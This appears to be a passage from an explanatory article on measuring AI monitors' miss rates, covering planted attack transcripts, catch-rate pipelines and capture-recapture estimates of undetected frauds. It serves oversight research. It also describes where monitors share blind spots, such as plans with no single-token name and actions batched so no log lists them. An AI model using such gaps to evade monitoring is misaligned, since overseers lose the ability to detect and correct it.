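The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Sixty invoices made by changing the names and amounts on a few templates provide much less evidence than 60 unrelated ones. If they counted as only 20 independent cases, the limit would rise to about 14%.

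A monitor's miss rate should be reported alongside its false-alarm rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) measures both on 3,010 labelled examples that pair misbehaviour with harmless behaviour in question answering, coding and reasoning. It tested 22 language models as monitors and found large differences between them. It also found a consistent trade-off, in which monitors with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms.

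Pairing also helps show what a monitor responds to. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants errors in records of AI agents doing medical tasks and compares each faulty record with its correct original. The study separates errors that change the agent's final answer from those that don't. It also varies whether the judging model sees the agent's actions, the replies from the patient-records system and the agent's reasoning. A judge that reads only the answer has no evidence of an unsafe step that leaves the answer unchanged, however capable the judge is.

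In a real system, a flag is only one step towards catching something. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic monitor the agents they use for their own work. Both companies write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, and check whether a monitor flags them. Anthropic reports how often the monitor does so, but not how many of those transcripts reach a human, although later filters can discard some. GovAI recommends publishing the figures for each stage, which would allow outsiders to multiply them:

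overall share caught = share of activity monitored × share flagged × share of flags sent to a human × share the human escalates

A hypothetical company might monitor 90% of its agents' activity with a monitor that flags 95% of attacks in that activity. If 80% of those flags reach a reviewer and the reviewer escalates 90% of them, the company catches about 62% of all attacks. The 95% figure alone would make the system look much better than it is.

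GovAI points out that a monitor's catch rate on planted cases is informative only if those cases resemble natural ones. This resemblance is the hardest thing to establish. Planted cases are often easier to catch, because their writers can include only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of. The writers may also use obvious words or explicit instructions that appear in the readout, or train a model so narrowly that it keeps representing its fault.

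If natural cases come in several kinds, the overall catch rate is an average weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of frauds that the model reasons about and 40% of those that it approves by routine. If all 60 planted cases are of the reasoned kind, the test will give a catch rate of about 98%. But if 30% of natural cases are routine, the true rate is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 40% ≈ 81%. Nobody knows these proportions for a deployed model, and planting more reasoned cases would make the estimate more precise but still too high.

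Planted cases can also be harder to catch than natural ones, because a tester who tries to defeat the monitor may hide the misbehaviour better than a model would. The catch rate on such cases can still serve as a cautious estimate, but only if the tester has found the monitor's real weaknesses.

### Two monitors and the events that neither flagged

Ecologists use a method called capture and recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method can use real events, so it avoids the problem of making test cases realistic.

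As an illustration, suppose two monitors watch the invoice-approval model for a month. After people have checked every flag, the first monitor has found 40 real frauds and the second has found 30, with 24 in common. The second monitor caught 24 of the 40 that the first one found, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the frauds, there were 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. In general,

total events = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both

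Together, the monitors found 46 frauds, so about four went undetected. Multiplying the number that only the first monitor found (16) by the number that only the second found (6), then dividing by the 24 that both found, gives the same answer. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses this second calculation to estimate the number of deaths missing from both official and church records.

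With few events, the simple formula tends to be slightly biased. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two records of the disease, uses a corrected version by the statistician Chapman:

total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers found by each source and *m* is the number found by both. For the two monitors, the estimated total is 49.8, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 55. The true total can't be below 46, since people have confirmed that many, so the monitors may have jointly missed between zero and about nine. Dividing the counts by 50 gives estimated catch rates of 80% for the first monitor, 60% for the second, and about 92% for the two together.

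The auditor must check whether each flag is correct. If 10 of the 16 flags raised only by the first monitor were false alarms, that monitor's true count would be 30, and the estimated total would fall from 50 to 37.5. The auditor must also be able to tell when two flags refer to the same event. Missing a match lowers the overlap and makes the estimate too high, and a false match makes it too low.

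#### When both monitors miss the same things

The formula assumes that the second monitor is as likely to catch a fraud the first missed as one the first caught. Suppose there were 100 frauds, and only 50 of them put a recognisable word into the model's reportable states. Both monitors read such words. The first catches 80% of the 50 and the second catches 60%, independently. They find 40 and 30 frauds, with 24 in common, as before. The formula still gives a total of 50, but the true total is 100, and together the monitors missed 54 frauds rather than the four it implies.

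The three counts don't distinguish these two situations. Two readouts tied to a model's vocabulary could easily produce the second. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. Both could miss a plan that has no single-token name, and their agreement on the other cases would make them look as if they miss almost nothing together.

Monitors that read text can also share blind spots. *All Monitoring Papers*, from the AI safety lab Apollo Research, reports that Anthropic's models give very similar judgements when they act as monitors, and that averaging the scores of models from several providers consistently worked better than running one model several times. Two monitors from the same family would therefore be a poor choice for capture-recapture, even if each is a good monitor.

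The problem is most severe when one source finds only the obvious cases. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. With complete overlap, the formula gives an estimate of zero missed events. But employees may notice only blatant misbehaviour, which any reasonable monitor would also catch, so GovAI concludes that we can learn little from the result.

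Medical statisticians have long known about this bias. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how it can arise in Norway. When police and labour inspectors know about a death at work, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard about it too, so is more likely to record it as work-related. The sources then overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimate is too low. If being in one source makes a case less likely to appear in the other, the estimate is too high. The paper cites earlier warnings that researchers can't use the data to test the assumption of independence directly.

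Researchers can reduce the problem by merging linked sources or adding another. In the Philippine study, researchers merged two official sources into one list because they were so closely linked, then compared that list with the church records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third lets researchers estimate how far the other two depend on each other. Researchers must still make an assumption, since all three sources may miss the same cases.

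#### Uses on AI systems

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied the method to two automated text classifiers that searched a sample of 2,000 markets for relevant ones, one by keyword and the other by meaning. They flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, making 75 in all. Chapman's formula gave an estimate of about 91 relevant markets in the sample, with an interval of 78 to 104. Two classifiers that read the same text probably miss some of the same markets, so the paper treats 91 as a check on how the classifiers fail, not as a reliable total.

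*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tests this more directly. An AI agent's logs can lose entries, for example when the program that forwards them stops running. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the two programs that forwarded the logs, and kept a separate record of the true number of actions so that the estimates could be checked.

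In the main condition, each of the 277 usable runs had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in no log. With only the two logs that failed during the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 runs, and the estimates were about 54 actions too low on average. Theodoro then added a record that did not depend on the forwarding programs. It showed what had changed by the end of the run, such as edited files and sent messages. With this record, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs.

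That is strong evidence that a source that fails for different reasons can make the method work, at least on this system. The success rate of 269 out of 277 is uncertain, partly because Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting all of those as failures lowers the rate to 90%. The runs also reused the same sessions, so they were not fully independent.

Theodoro also simulated losses and found that the method could fail without warning. In one test, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-of-run record could not capture. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, while the intervals became only slightly wider. In another, an agent could run many actions through a single batch command, and no log listed those actions separately. One model sent 97% of its actions this way, and the intervals contained the true number only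 20% of the time. For a monitor, the equivalent would be a type of computation that neither readout covers.

When the dependence is unknown, an auditor can at least calculate how much it would matter. The odds ratio compares the second monitor's odds of catching a fraud that the first one caught with its odds of catching one that the first one missed. It equals 1 if the monitors are independent, and

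events missed by both = odds ratio × (only first × only second) ÷ both

For the two invoice monitors, an odds ratio of 1 gives four missed frauds and an odds ratio of 2 gives eight. In the example with 100 frauds, the odds ratio is 13.5, which gives the correct figure of 54 missed frauds. The odds ratio can't be calculated from the monitors' flags, so the auditor has to justify a range for it from what else is known about the monitors.

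Theodoro cites two related uses. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit is by treating each of several audit approaches as a separate catch. The other counts labelling errors found by several language models acting as judges. Its intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a simple count of the errors found.

None of this is necessary when someone can number every event at its source. A payment system that numbers each approval has a complete list of approvals, and an auditor can check a random sample of them for fraud. The sample can also serve as the second source. Suppose there are 100 frauds, and the auditor checks a random 30% of payments, which includes 30 of the frauds, and recognises them all. About 15 of those 30 will have left no trace in the model's reportable states, and the monitor will have caught 12 of the other 15. If the monitor caught 40 frauds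 overall, the formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. This is the correct total because the auditor's choice of payments didn't depend on what the model was disposed to say.
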